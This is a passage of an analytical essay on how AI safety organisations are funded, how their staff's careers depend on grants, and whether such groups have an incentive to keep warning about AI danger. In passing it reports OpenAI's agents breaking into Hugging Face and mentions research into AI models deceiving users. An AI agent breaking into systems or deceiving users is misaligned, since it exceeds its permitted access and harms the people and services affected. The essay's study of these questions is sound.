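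With so few recommenders, one person's priorities can matter a lot. In 2025 Mowshowitz gave low priority to training programmes because he expected others to fund them. If several recommenders had reasoned the same way, a good training programme could have lost its funding even though none of them thought badly of it.

### Regranting and small fast grants

SFF gives budgets to chosen individuals, called speculators, who make grants on their own judgement, a practice known as regranting. An applicant needs only one speculator's approval to get a grant. Most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month, and a charity usually has its money about twenty business days after that, although legal checks can add one to three months. Some speculators let SFF publish their names and others stay anonymous. Rejected applicants receive a notice but no feedback.

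SFF adjusts speculators' budgets through "impact futures" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025), which it settles in a later grant round. Speculators' budgets then depend on how well they predict recommenders' opinions, which gives them a reason to back organisations they expect recommenders to like. Those opinions may or may not be a good guide to what reduces the danger.

Small funds often spread the decision over several people. At the former LTFF, one fund manager investigated an application and scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, at one point 2.9. Under this rule, unlike in the S-process, a sceptic's low score could block a project that one colleague strongly favoured. The fund told the Center for AI Policy in a standard refusal that it had too many applications to explain its reasons.

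Other small funds accept weak evidence because a mistake costs them little. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its grants to venture capital, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended $530,000 for ARM Fund, so a researcher's grant from the fund may depend on two sets of grantmakers.

Longview can respond to urgent requests within days from its Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, and Longview publishes an annual report on its grants. The blog Astral Codex Ten is unusually frank about why it chooses its grant winners, most of whom don't work on AI. It gave $50,000 for software to detect fabricated data, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says of projects like this that "we don't always expect it to go anywhere".

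### Judging a grant without an outcome

A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened can't measure results the way a mosquito net charity can, by counting malaria cases and changing its methods if they don't fall. Suppose a grant, if it works, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would make it an extremely good grant. The chance of no catastrophe is then 91% if the grant worked and 90% if it did nothing. If no catastrophe comes, a funder who began with even odds that the grant worked should raise that estimate from 50% to only 50.3%. It might take decades to learn even that much, and the funder needs to decide about renewal next year.

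So grantmakers look at results they can see sooner, such as the number of people an organisation has trained. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first group had five fellows. Hazell quotes Coefficient's Alexander Berger as saying that each cohort now has around 100 people and that, by the programme's own report, over 80% of alumni work in AI safety and security. The grant clearly achieved its purpose. But the figures measure the growth of the field, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary would think those alumni were wasting their talent.

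Policy influence is closer to the goal but harder to check. Hazell writes that many of the best successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. They may well be real, but an outsider can't tell a confidential success from an exaggerated one. Researchers can point to published papers, which other specialists can judge, but a good paper on controlling an AI system still might not affect what any company does.

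Betting on a few great successes makes learning even harder, because a fund that expects most of its grants to fail can't conclude much when one does. SFF generally doesn't follow what its grantees do after a grant, so its recommenders learn about past work mostly from the grantee's next application and from whatever they happen to have heard.

Because there is so little evidence about results, grants depend heavily on the grantmaker's own view of the danger. One grantmaker writes in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that an AI far more capable than people would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if it did not share human goals, and that current methods will produce such an AI by default. He therefore funds only work that might delay or avert that outcome. His funding is consistent with his beliefs, and he is open about it, but he is unlikely to fund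 a project that would look valuable only to someone less worried.

### Living on a twelve-month runway

A grantee's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it has. For example, an invented organisation has eight staff, spends $100,000 a month and starts the year with a single grant of $1.2 million. If it hopes to renew the grant through a round that follows SFF's 2026 calendar, its year goes like this.

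| Date | Money left | Runway | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $1,200,000 | 12 months | The grant arrives |
| 22 April | about $835,000 | about 8 months | The renewal application is due |
| 30 September | $300,000 | 3 months | The funder announces its decision |
| 31 December | $0 | none | The new money should have arrived |

In the application, the director can describe less than four months of work under the grant. If notice pay and the rest of the lease would cost $200,000, she must start closing down by the end of October unless she is sure more money is coming. A delay of a little over a month in the announcement would force her to give notice to staff whose salaries the funder was about to renew.

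With $2.4 million for two years, she could wait until the second April before applying. She would still have about $835,000 in the bank and would have nearly sixteen months of work to show. Some large grantees, including BlueDot and Redwood, get this kind of security.

Organisations that depend on SFF have to apply again each time, and different people may read the application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $54,000 for MIRI and $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. In 2025, MIRI's recommendation rose to $1,607,000 and the lobbying arm's fell to $772,000. These changes could have happened without any change in the quality of their work, since most of the known recommenders were new and the total had grown from $19 million to $34 million. MIRI would receive $1,392,000 of its 2025 recommendation only if it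 raised the same amount from other donors by the end of that year.

Mowshowitz thinks that constant fundraising has "a severe warping effect" on research, because people who must keep justifying their existence choose work that is easy to explain and avoid ambitious projects. His own blog exists because anonymous donors support him with essentially no conditions, and he would like more people to have the same freedom. He also warns donors against giving only to organisations in trouble, since this rewards a director for letting her best project run short of cash and gives her a reason to exaggerate how close the organisation is to closing. Charities unrelated to AI would have the same incentive.

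### Where a preference for alarming results could enter

A funder can favour people who are already worried about AI risk through the wording of its call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research said that the world should prepare for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. A researcher who wanted to test how likely such systems are could reasonably apply, but one who already thought them very unlikely would have less reason to.

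Applicants also choose which findings to put first. A recommender who only skims the application may pay more attention to a frightening result in the first paragraph than to a careful null result on page six. This gives applicants a reason to emphasise alarming findings, even if the recommender would have been just as impressed by the null result after reading the whole application.

A preference for alarming results is most likely to appear at renewal, and it can appear there even when the grantmaker is unbiased. Suppose a team spends a year testing whether AI models deceive their users and finds that they don't. An honest grantmaker may well conclude that a second year of the same tests is worth less than the first. If the team had found deception, more tests would have looked urgent. The team therefore loses funding because its result was reassuring, and many such decisions could change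 which opinions are common in the field.

The effect should be weaker when a funder supports the organisation as a whole. SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, sometimes of a particular project or research group, so a team that has settled one question can usually move on to another without asking. A grantmaker may also trust the team more for having reported an unexciting result. Some grantmakers may value that trust enough to make up for the lost urgency, but a team with twelve months of funding left can't be sure in advance.

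Other parts of the process can't introduce a preference for alarm. The S-process software compares numbers, and grantees' findings are not among its inputs, so any such preference must come from the recommenders' curves or the funder's choice of recommenders. Once SFF's money has arrived, the organisation can publish a reassuring result and keep all of it, apart from any matching money it has yet to earn. A funder such as Coefficient can withhold a second payment if the grantee misses a milestone, but the grantee's findings don't affect a milestone such as hiring a research director. Some grantees don't produce findings about AI at all. SecureDNA, which was recommended for $1.5 million in 2025, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences.

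The published records can't show how often funders prefer alarming work, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the organisations it recommends without giving reasons and doesn't list those it refuses. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the recommenders' curves to work out where another $15 million would have gone. The largest share, $1.21 million, would have gone to METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. This is a small piece of evidence against a strong preference for alarming work, because METR's measurements can show slow progress as well as fast.

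## Who works in these organisations and what their careers depend on

The threat of losing a grant matters more to people who would struggle to find similar work elsewhere. In September 2025 the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Donors didn't pay all of them. The underlying list includes about 110 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about 135 at public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and well over 100 in university groups.

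These are one person's estimates, made by finding organisations with an AI search tool, visiting their websites and guessing how many staff worked on AI safety. Apart Research, a technical group, appears in the list twice. A commenter from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list. An academic thought the total was much too low, because many researchers work on safety without joining an organisation that uses the label.

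### From a student group to a job

Many people come into the field as students. In 2023 Coefficient's capacity-building team, which funds recruitment and training, asked 329 people to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Asya, who works on the team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. It chose people who already did work it valued or seemed likely to, so the survey missed anyone the programmes had put off.

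The career stories Asya collected give some idea of whether belief or recruitment came first. Adam thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends. He met a leading researcher from Redwood at a retreat, trained at Redwood through MATS, and stayed. Catherine joined Oxford's effective altruism group, made friends who worried about AI, and argued with them until she became interested. After two fellowships she applied to Open Philanthropy. Nobody paid Catherine's friends to argue with her, but the defenders' claim that belief came before the money still fits Adam better.

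After a student group, the next step is often an introductory course. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. That is almost as many people as the whole field employed in September 2025, though the field has grown since and BlueDot probably counts a wider range of jobs. Many of its students would have entered the field without the course. 80,000 Hours supposes, for illustration, that the course made each of those nearly 1,000 people 10% more likely to join, which would amount to about 100 extra careers.

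A fellowship is harder to get. The MATS fellowship places people with an experienced researcher for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Most fellows who apply for a further six to twelve months of funded research get it. MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the median fellow is 27 and about 15% already have a doctorate. Other fellowships cover policy and journalism, and some place people in government offices or newsrooms.

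By September 2026, 631 people had taken part in MATS. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, published by MATS, reports that 75% of alumni now work in the field, slightly below the figure of over 80% that Berger cited. Their employers include Redwood, METR, MIRI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient itself, and the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Some of the money that donors spend on training therefore goes to train staff for the AI industry and people who will decide on later grants.

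Coefficient pays for something at nearly every stage before the first job, and someone can go from a campus reading group to a permanent post with Coefficient funding every step. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the team's largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and the shared offices where many of the organisations work. Once hired, nonprofit employees usually still depend on grants, but people who join a company or a government institute do not.

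The number of trainees has grown faster than the number of jobs is likely to grow. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 will complete other kinds. The total is twice the field's 2025 workforce. Some people do more than one fellowship, and some will return to university or go into industry, but many of the rest will compete for jobs that don't exist yet.

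Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find staff. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their needs in late 2025, and Kidd reports that managers typically say they have the money to hire but few good enough applicants. A fast-growing team needs people who can soon manage others, and a twelve-week fellowship rarely teaches management. A laid-off junior researcher would have to compete with this year's fellows, so junior staff have more reason than senior ones to worry about the next grant.

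### What staff could earn elsewhere

Defenders argue that anyone who mainly wanted money would work for an AI company. AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars, which 80,000 Hours says safety organisations can't match. The LTFF estimates that $1 million buys ten person-years of early-career work, or about $100,000 per person per year, and the MATS stipend is equivalent to about $77,000 a year, plus housing and meals. But the millions go to the most sought-after people, so comparing their pay with a beginner's grant greatly exaggerates what an ordinary fellow gives up.

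Pay outside engineering is closer to market rates. 80,000 Hours says that many organisations that recruit and train people for the field offer salaries comparable to those for similar private-sector jobs, though technical posts typically pay more. An events manager at one of these organisations may have given up little or no pay to work there.

People's financial incentive to keep an organisation going depends more on what they would lose by leaving now than on what they gave up to join. In an invented example, an engineer earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and has an offer of $400,000 from a company, while a programme manager there earns $120,000 and could get $90,000 elsewhere. If the nonprofit closed, the engineer would gain $200,000 a year and the manager would lose $30,000. The engineer therefore has no financial reason to keep the nonprofit open, while the manager has a modest one, which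 would be larger if finding a new job took six months.

Many people in the field are probably closer to the manager's position. 80,000 Hours warns that experience in recruiting and training people for AI safety counts for relatively little outside the field, and its *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives grantmakers a similar warning. These warnings are fairly credible, because the charity wants people to take such jobs and Coefficient is its main funder. The same skills are scarce inside the field. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, advertised a fellowship, thousands applied, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it. Someone who can do that job is fairly secure as long as donors keep paying for fellowships.

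Nearly half of the 2025 workforce was non-technical, but not all of them belong in this group. A lawyer can practise law elsewhere, and someone who has advised a senator on technology has experience that other employers recognise. A journalist with a general readership can change subject more easily than someone known only for essays on AI alignment. Among technical researchers, an engineer who trains and tests large models has skills that any AI company can use, but a specialist in the mathematical theory of rational agents may have few other employers.

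Even for engineers, an industry offer may depend on people taking the danger seriously. Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was tripling in size each year when Kidd spoke. A nonprofit researcher who moves there earns more without having to change her views on the risk. But if the companies decided that the risk was small, they would need fewer such teams, and a researcher still at a nonprofit might lose her best outside offer at the same time as her job. She would be more secure if she could also do ordinary engineering, as many safety researchers can.

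Accepting low pay for a while can also be a good investment. MATS alumni go on to jobs at the leading AI companies, so an ambitious person might take the stipend in the hope of a much larger salary later. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, based on a 2024 survey, reports that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. That could reflect devotion to the cause or career ambition, since people also take unpaid internships in well-paid professions. The same answer would be better evidence of devotion if it came from people who had stayed at nonprofits for several years.

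There is some evidence that people turn down other work for the cause. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and had other offers. Seed money from Coefficient let them start a new organisation, and she thinks they would probably have gone elsewhere if the decision had taken longer. 80,000 Hours also says that government AI safety institutes found hundreds of people with the right experience who were willing to give up well-paid corporate jobs. It doesn't say how many had actual offers, and people rarely make declined offers public. Those who stay at nonprofits therefore include both people who refused more money and people who never had the chance, and the argument from pay applies only to the first group.

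People can also take the industry salary and still support the cause. After Benjamin, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, published an appeal for donations to AI safety, one reader replied that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to give more. At the LTFF's rate, that would pay for two years of early-career work. Earning an industry salary and donating is a fairly comfortable option for someone who worries about AI and also wants to be rich, so people who turn it down probably care more about the work itself than about money.

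### Friendship, status and a sense of purpose

People who care little about money may still want to keep their friends, their reputation and the feeling that their work matters. In the MATS alumni survey, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Naci Cankaya, an alumnus now at MIRI, describes a "strong sense of camaraderie and conviction" in the field. Someone like Adam, whose close friends came from an AI safety group, could strain friendships and risk a salary by deciding that the danger was overstated.

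Some jobs in the field practically require conviction. 80,000 Hours says that if it had to pick one trait shared by people who succeed at recruiting and training others for the field, it would be sincere dedication to AI safety. This is sensible, since a recruiter who doubts the cause won't recruit well. But someone in such a job who came to doubt the danger would have to leave or pretend, while an engineer with the same doubts could go on testing models. The people least able to use the argument from pay are therefore also those whose work depends most on continuing to believe in the danger.

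A financial sacrifice can make a belief harder to give up. An engineer who has turned down $200,000 a year for five years has given up $1 million because she believes AI is dangerous, and she would find it painful to conclude that she was wrong. Her sacrifice is strong evidence that she is sincere, but it doesn't show that she would readily accept reassuring evidence. People at AI companies have comparable attachments, since they have friends at work too, many believe their products will do great good, and their shares are worth more if the products succeed.

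### Working, living and moving together

The field is small and its members often live and work close together. MATS houses its fellows in Berkeley and provides lunch and dinner. Many organisations share offices at Constellation in Berkeley or the London Initiative for Safe AI. People argue in public on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and meet at conferences and retreats. Asya says that even events of fairly ordinary quality can have a large effect on careers, and speculates that meeting people at a similar stage makes a career change feel possible. So where people happen to live and whom they meet can affect whether they join.

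Starting an organisation is much easier when people in the field already know each other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders need to trust one another, and the programme let them see each other's work before committing to anything. Kidd was in the first MATS group, whose members were nominated from the course that later became BlueDot. Oliver Zhang, who helped start MATS, left to co-found the Center for AI Safety.

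People also move readily between organisations that ask for money and those that give it. Hazell went from one funder to another, and a former Coefficient employee wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to grantmaking. MATS's alumni page describes Thomas Larsen as the founder of the Center for AI Policy and a guest fund manager at the LTFF. The LTFF was one of the funds that refused the Center money, so such ties don't guarantee a grant. Others move between nonprofits and AI companies, and some people in the field have family or financial ties to Anthropic.

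Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd on his podcast, had financial ties to MATS in both directions. He had donated to it and supported it as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and MATS had recently begun sponsoring his podcast. He disclosed all of this at the start and joked about the "circular flow of funds". The disclosure lets listeners discount his praise, but he still had a stake in the programme.

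The field is so small that someone who criticises an organisation may need a reference from its director a year later. Kidd tells applicants that they need references from people the field trusts, and 80,000 Hours notes that a good reputation spreads quickly because the field is so densely connected. A bad reputation presumably spreads quickly too. Grantmakers have the most power in these relationships, and 80,000 Hours warns them that they will have to refuse "people whose careers depend on your support". A junior researcher might reasonably keep quiet about a weak paper by someone who advises a funder.

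### How uniform the field is

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson accused AI safety of being a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff think the rationalist community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong is partly responsible. It gave the field its vocabulary, its preference for calculation and its standards for a good argument. Coefficient's survey gives the charge some support, because many respondents came through the same few institutions and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences. Five respondents named one online AI safety course, and many more presumably read much the same material in their student groups.

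However, people in the field disagree sharply about how to respond to the danger. MIRI's leaders think that making a very capable AI share human values is extremely difficult and that AI abilities may leap ahead suddenly. According to Campos and Schiff, a rival group that included Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, began to expect slower progress and easier technical problems from about 2015. Many of the pessimists therefore want to halt the development of advanced AI, while many of the others want to work with the companies and use AI systems to help with safety research.

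Some people in the field think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up dangerous work. The grant's defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted that the programme had done more good than harm. An organisation concerned only with its own growth would probably have kept it going.

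People who work in these organisations also report good news about AI. In January 2026, Kidd said that language models understood human values, contrary to what many had expected, and that he knew of few if any cases where training had spontaneously produced sustained, purposeful deception. He thought the situation was better than many people had imagined five or ten years earlier, though serious trouble might still be coming. He was speaking six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he might say it differently now. But he said it publicly while running the largest programme for training new safety researchers, which depends on donors who worry about AI.

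Most of these disputes are between people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can learn the field's arguments and use its forums like anyone else, but has little reason to spend a career there. MATS's selection process doesn't obviously exclude such a person. For its experimental research track in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, with no separate mark for how worried the applicant was. But applicants had to describe their motivation at the first stage and, at the last, convince a mentor who had usually made AI safety a career.

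## The argument that organisations paid to study a danger will keep finding it

A critic can accept that nearly everyone in these organisations is sincere and still doubt that the organisations would stop warning if the danger turned out to be small. The worry is about self-perpetuation, an organisation's tendency to act in ways that keep people thinking the problem it exists to address is unsolved.

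Self-perpetuation is easy to confuse with other faults. Suppose a charity tests a river for lead and the water is clean. If the director announces that she found lead, she is lying. If one sample was slightly high and she tells reporters that the river is poisoning children, that is threat inflation, which means stating a danger as greater than the speaker's evidence supports. If she doubts the clean result and has the samples retested, although she would have accepted a bad result at once, she is engaging in what psychologists call motivated reasoning, perhaps without noticing. If she honestly reports that there is no lead and starts testing for mercury, that is self-perpetuation. The charity carries on and the neighbours keep worrying about the river, although nobody has said anything false.

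Whether the switch to mercury counts as self-perpetuation depends on why she made it. She is doing her job if she switched because a factory upstream uses mercury, but the critic is right if she would have found another metal to look for regardless of what was upstream. The press release would look the same in both cases. Her salary doesn't show which reason is true, since fire inspectors also earn a living from work they believe in, and few people suspect them of wanting fires.

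AI risk organisations are harder to judge than the river charity. Lead has a legal limit, so the charity can finish testing for it. There is no agreed result that would show advanced AI to be safe, so an AI risk organisation can nearly always point to something it hasn't tested yet, and it may well be right that somebody should test it.

### Police, polio and professional movements

The sociologist Howard Becker described a version of the problem in *Outsiders* (1963). He divided the people behind moral rules, whom he called moral entrepreneurs, into crusaders who get the rules made and enforcers who apply them for a living. According to lecture notes on his chapter, djjr-courses' *Becker*, enforcers have to keep justifying their jobs, so they claim both that the problem is close to a solution and that it is worse than ever. A drugs squad might lose its budget if it reported only success,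 or its commander if it reported only failure. An AI risk organisation renewing a grant is in much the same position, because it has to show that last year's money did some good and that plenty of danger remains.

Enforcers may not all face this pressure. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015) examines in what respect Becker's description fits police officers who monitor cannabis shops in Rotterdam. Such officers could look for trouble without needing to find it if a city would keep employing them after a quiet year. The pressure would then come from how an employer pays for the work, and staff at a government AI institute may feel less of it than staff at a nonprofit with a twelve-month grant.

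The usual example of an organisation that outlived its problem is the American charity now called the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers joined. The sociologist David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), when a vaccine was already in use. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, an article in Engage Journal, raises the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. The charity later turned to birth defects and premature birth.

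This is evidence that organisations look for reasons to continue, but it gives little support to the charge against AI risk groups. The charity helped pay for the vaccine that made its original work unnecessary, then changed its cause instead of pretending that polio was still spreading. Some AI risk organisations could do something similar. A group that advises governments on AI could probably advise them on engineered viruses, and several of its donors already fund that work. A group that studies only the mathematics of aligning a superintelligence would have fewer other causes to take up.

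McCarthy and Zald's work is closer to the present dispute. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), they argued that money, labour and organisation matter more to a movement's growth than worsening grievances, the usual explanation. They were especially interested in what they called professional movement organisations, where paid staff do most of the work. These organisations raise money mainly from sympathisers who don't stand to benefit directly, and ask little else of them. According to AcaWiki's summary of their earlier monograph, *The trend of social movements in America*, they attributed the growth of activism in mid-century America to an increase in available resources.

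McCarthy and Zald's example of a lobby started from above is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. Trade unions created a lobbying group, which organised pensioners only after the bill was before Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that old people weren't complaining. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume, for some purposes, that organisers can define, create and manipulate grievances. But they also wrote that the elderly no doubt needed money for medical care, a point that critics of AI risk groups tend to leave out.

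McCarthy and Zald also "assume" that movement organisations, once formed, behave "as though organizational survival were the primary goal" and pursue other goals only when survival is secure. Critics believe almost exactly this about AI risk organisations. But McCarthy and Zald used the assumption as a starting point for their hypotheses, so citing it does not show that nonprofits put survival first. They also drew their cases mostly from American organisations of the left.

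Later sociologists gave grievances more weight than McCarthy and Zald had. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, critically assessed their theory and proposed a model in which resources, organisation and political opportunity matter alongside discontent. The growth of the AI risk field fits both views. Its workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while donors gave more and AI systems became much more capable.

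Moskovitz and Tallinn also differ from the donors to a typical professional movement, because they would die in an AI catastrophe with everybody else. If they believe the danger is real, they are partly paying for their own safety and have a reason to want an accurate estimate of the danger. By contrast, a rich American who gave to a farmworkers' campaign in the 1970s didn't pick fruit, so he lost little if the campaign described conditions wrongly.

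### Andreessen, Ng and Sacks

The best-known version of the charge against AI risk groups comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows economists' distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers benefited from it because they could sell alcohol without legal competition. In his view, the Baptists of AI risk sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation that keeps out smaller rivals.

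He then reclassified some of the apparent Baptists as bootleggers. AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are, he wrote, "paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". As an example of people who receive grants to spread panic, he linked to a grant announcement by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed the following year.

Salaried researchers don't fit well among the bootleggers. A bootlegger profits from prohibition, so he wants it to pass and stay in force. A campaigner makes her living from the campaign and could lose her job if a law solved the problem, so self-interest should make her want the law to come close to passing but never pass. Her motive would match the bootlegger's only if the law also created jobs for people like her, for instance by requiring companies to hire outside safety testers. Some proposals would do that,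 but Andreessen didn't make this argument.

Andreessen was also careless about whom he accused. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of his essay, followed the link Andreessen cited as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project in which researchers the university already employed looked for benefits as well as dangers and found both. Jacobs calls the accusation a lie. Whatever Andreessen intended, the example doesn't support his claim, because Stanford would have paid these researchers even if they had found nothing to worry about.

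Andreessen conceded that he had to answer people's arguments as well as question their motives. His main answer was that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what observation would prove the believers wrong and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. These questions are a better challenge than the remark about pay. If an organisation can't name any result that would reassure it, it will probably keep warning whatever happens, even if its staff are unpaid.

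The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the accusation more briefly to American senators later that year. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he said that nonprofits have a "financial incentive to create phantoms" so that they can raise funds to fight them. He said that large companies also have an incentive, because they want licensing rules that would burden competitors who give their software away, and that individuals who talk loudly about AI harm get speaking fees and attention. He accepted that some of the people who promote such fears are sincere.

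Ng's proposed remedy would also pay people to study danger. He wanted Congress to give more money to the Department of Energy and to NIST, the federal standards agency, so that their staff could estimate the probability of each catastrophe and filter out the unrealistic ones. These agencies have plenty of other work, so their staff could dismiss a worry and still have jobs. His proposal makes sense if his real objection is to organisations that would have nothing left to do if they dismissed the danger they study.

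By November 2025 David Sacks was making the charge from the White House, blaming distrust of AI on a "doomer industrial complex", according to Fortune. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research into who funds these groups, so his complaint was mainly about the donors. If a few rich people are buying public opinion, the groups they pay need not be trying to preserve themselves, and should shrink as soon as the donors lose interest. If the self-perpetuation argument is right, the groups would instead try to keep the donors worried.

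### From an organisation's income to its warnings

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI risk organisation's income depends on how dangerous people think AI is.
2. The organisation can influence what they think.
3. It responds to the incentive.
4. So its warnings deserve little weight.

If Moskovitz and Tallinn decided that AI was not dangerous, many of these organisations would close. But an organisation can't always raise more money by sounding more alarmed, because donors also want to know whether it can do anything about the danger. Suppose one organisation puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and can plausibly reduce it by a tenth, or one percentage point. Another puts the chance at 90%, but thinks the situation is so bad that its work would reduce it by only a hundredth, or 0.9 of a point. A donor who took each at its word would expect a slightly smaller reduction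 in risk from the second.

Coefficient's giving roughly fits this. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, and Coefficient has given it less than half as much in total as Redwood received in a single grant. Redwood is more hopeful about using untrusted AI systems safely. Coefficient also had doubts about MIRI's research, so pessimism may not explain the difference. Still, the message that attracts the most money seems to be that the danger is serious and the applicant can reduce it, which is close to what Becker's enforcers say. The incentive to raise the alarm remains despite this objection, but it favours moderate alarm over despair.

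An organisation with money can reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on ControlAI, a campaign group that pays YouTube creators to talk about the danger. The videos on the group's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Some of the viewers may have skipped the sponsored part or come away unconvinced.

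But SciShow's viewers don't pay ControlAI's salaries. The argument requires organisations to influence their donors, and in this field the donors often believed in the danger first and paid organisations to persuade other people. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make elite institutions take existential risk from AI seriously.

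Grantees can still affect how worried their donors remain. Grantmakers get much of their information about AI from people they fund, and some used to work for them. A successful public campaign can also impress a donor who wants to see results, which gives campaigners a reason to alarm even people who will never donate. But events outside nonprofits' control also affect how worried people are. The release of ChatGPT and the entry of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face probably each changed more minds than any sponsored video.

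The hardest part of the argument to test is whether organisations respond to the incentive, because an organisation that believes in a danger and one that profits from it will mostly do the same things. The useful cases are those where belief and financial interest would lead to different behaviour.

MIRI is one such case, because its need for money has varied a great deal. It ran no public fundraising campaign from 2020 to 2024, because gifts from Ethereum investors and Open Philanthropy had left it with large reserves. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an essay for *Time* arguing that a pause in AI development would not go far enough. The essay was among the statements that most offended Andreessen, who linked to it as an example of the extreme restrictions that believers wanted. If MIRI's warnings were mainly a way to raise money, one would expect them to have softened in those years.

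MIRI returned to fundraising at the end of 2025, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already argued the book's thesis when MIRI was financially comfortable, so a wish to promote the fundraiser doesn't explain it.

The case is a limited test of the argument. McCarthy and Zald expected organisations to pursue other goals once their survival was secure, as MIRI's was, so its behaviour is consistent with their view. MIRI also needed little courage to keep an opinion that its largest donors shared. And its message may have stayed the same through rich and poor years because nothing can change it. That would mean MIRI wasn't saying things for money, but it wouldn't make its warnings any more informative.

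Lightcone's closure of a core programme is another case in which an organisation's beliefs conflicted with its interests. Campos and Schiff explain that Lightcone's staff worried the programme could help speed up AI progress. People in the field call this a capabilities externality, meaning that work intended to make AI safer also makes it more powerful.

Lightcone's closure of the programme is good evidence against the idea that these organisations will do anything to grow. It is weaker evidence that they would stop raising the alarm, because the staff closed the programme out of fear of AI, and Lightcone itself survived. There would be stronger evidence against self-perpetuation if a group closed because its own research had convinced its staff that AI was fairly safe. But such closures would be rare if the danger were real, and also if organisations were good at protecting themselves,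 so a shortage of them proves little.

The evidence on this premise is therefore mixed. It counts against the crude version, in which leaders adjust their claims about the danger to suit their organisation's finances, but an organisation may still investigate new worries more eagerly than it checks whether old ones have gone away. The river charity could do that for years without lying. The incentive also affects people unevenly, since many engineers could earn more elsewhere if their organisation closed.

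### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that AI is safe. Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a smoke alarm salesman tells a customer that her kitchen is on fire, she should still check the kitchen, even if he told her because he wants to sell her an alarm.

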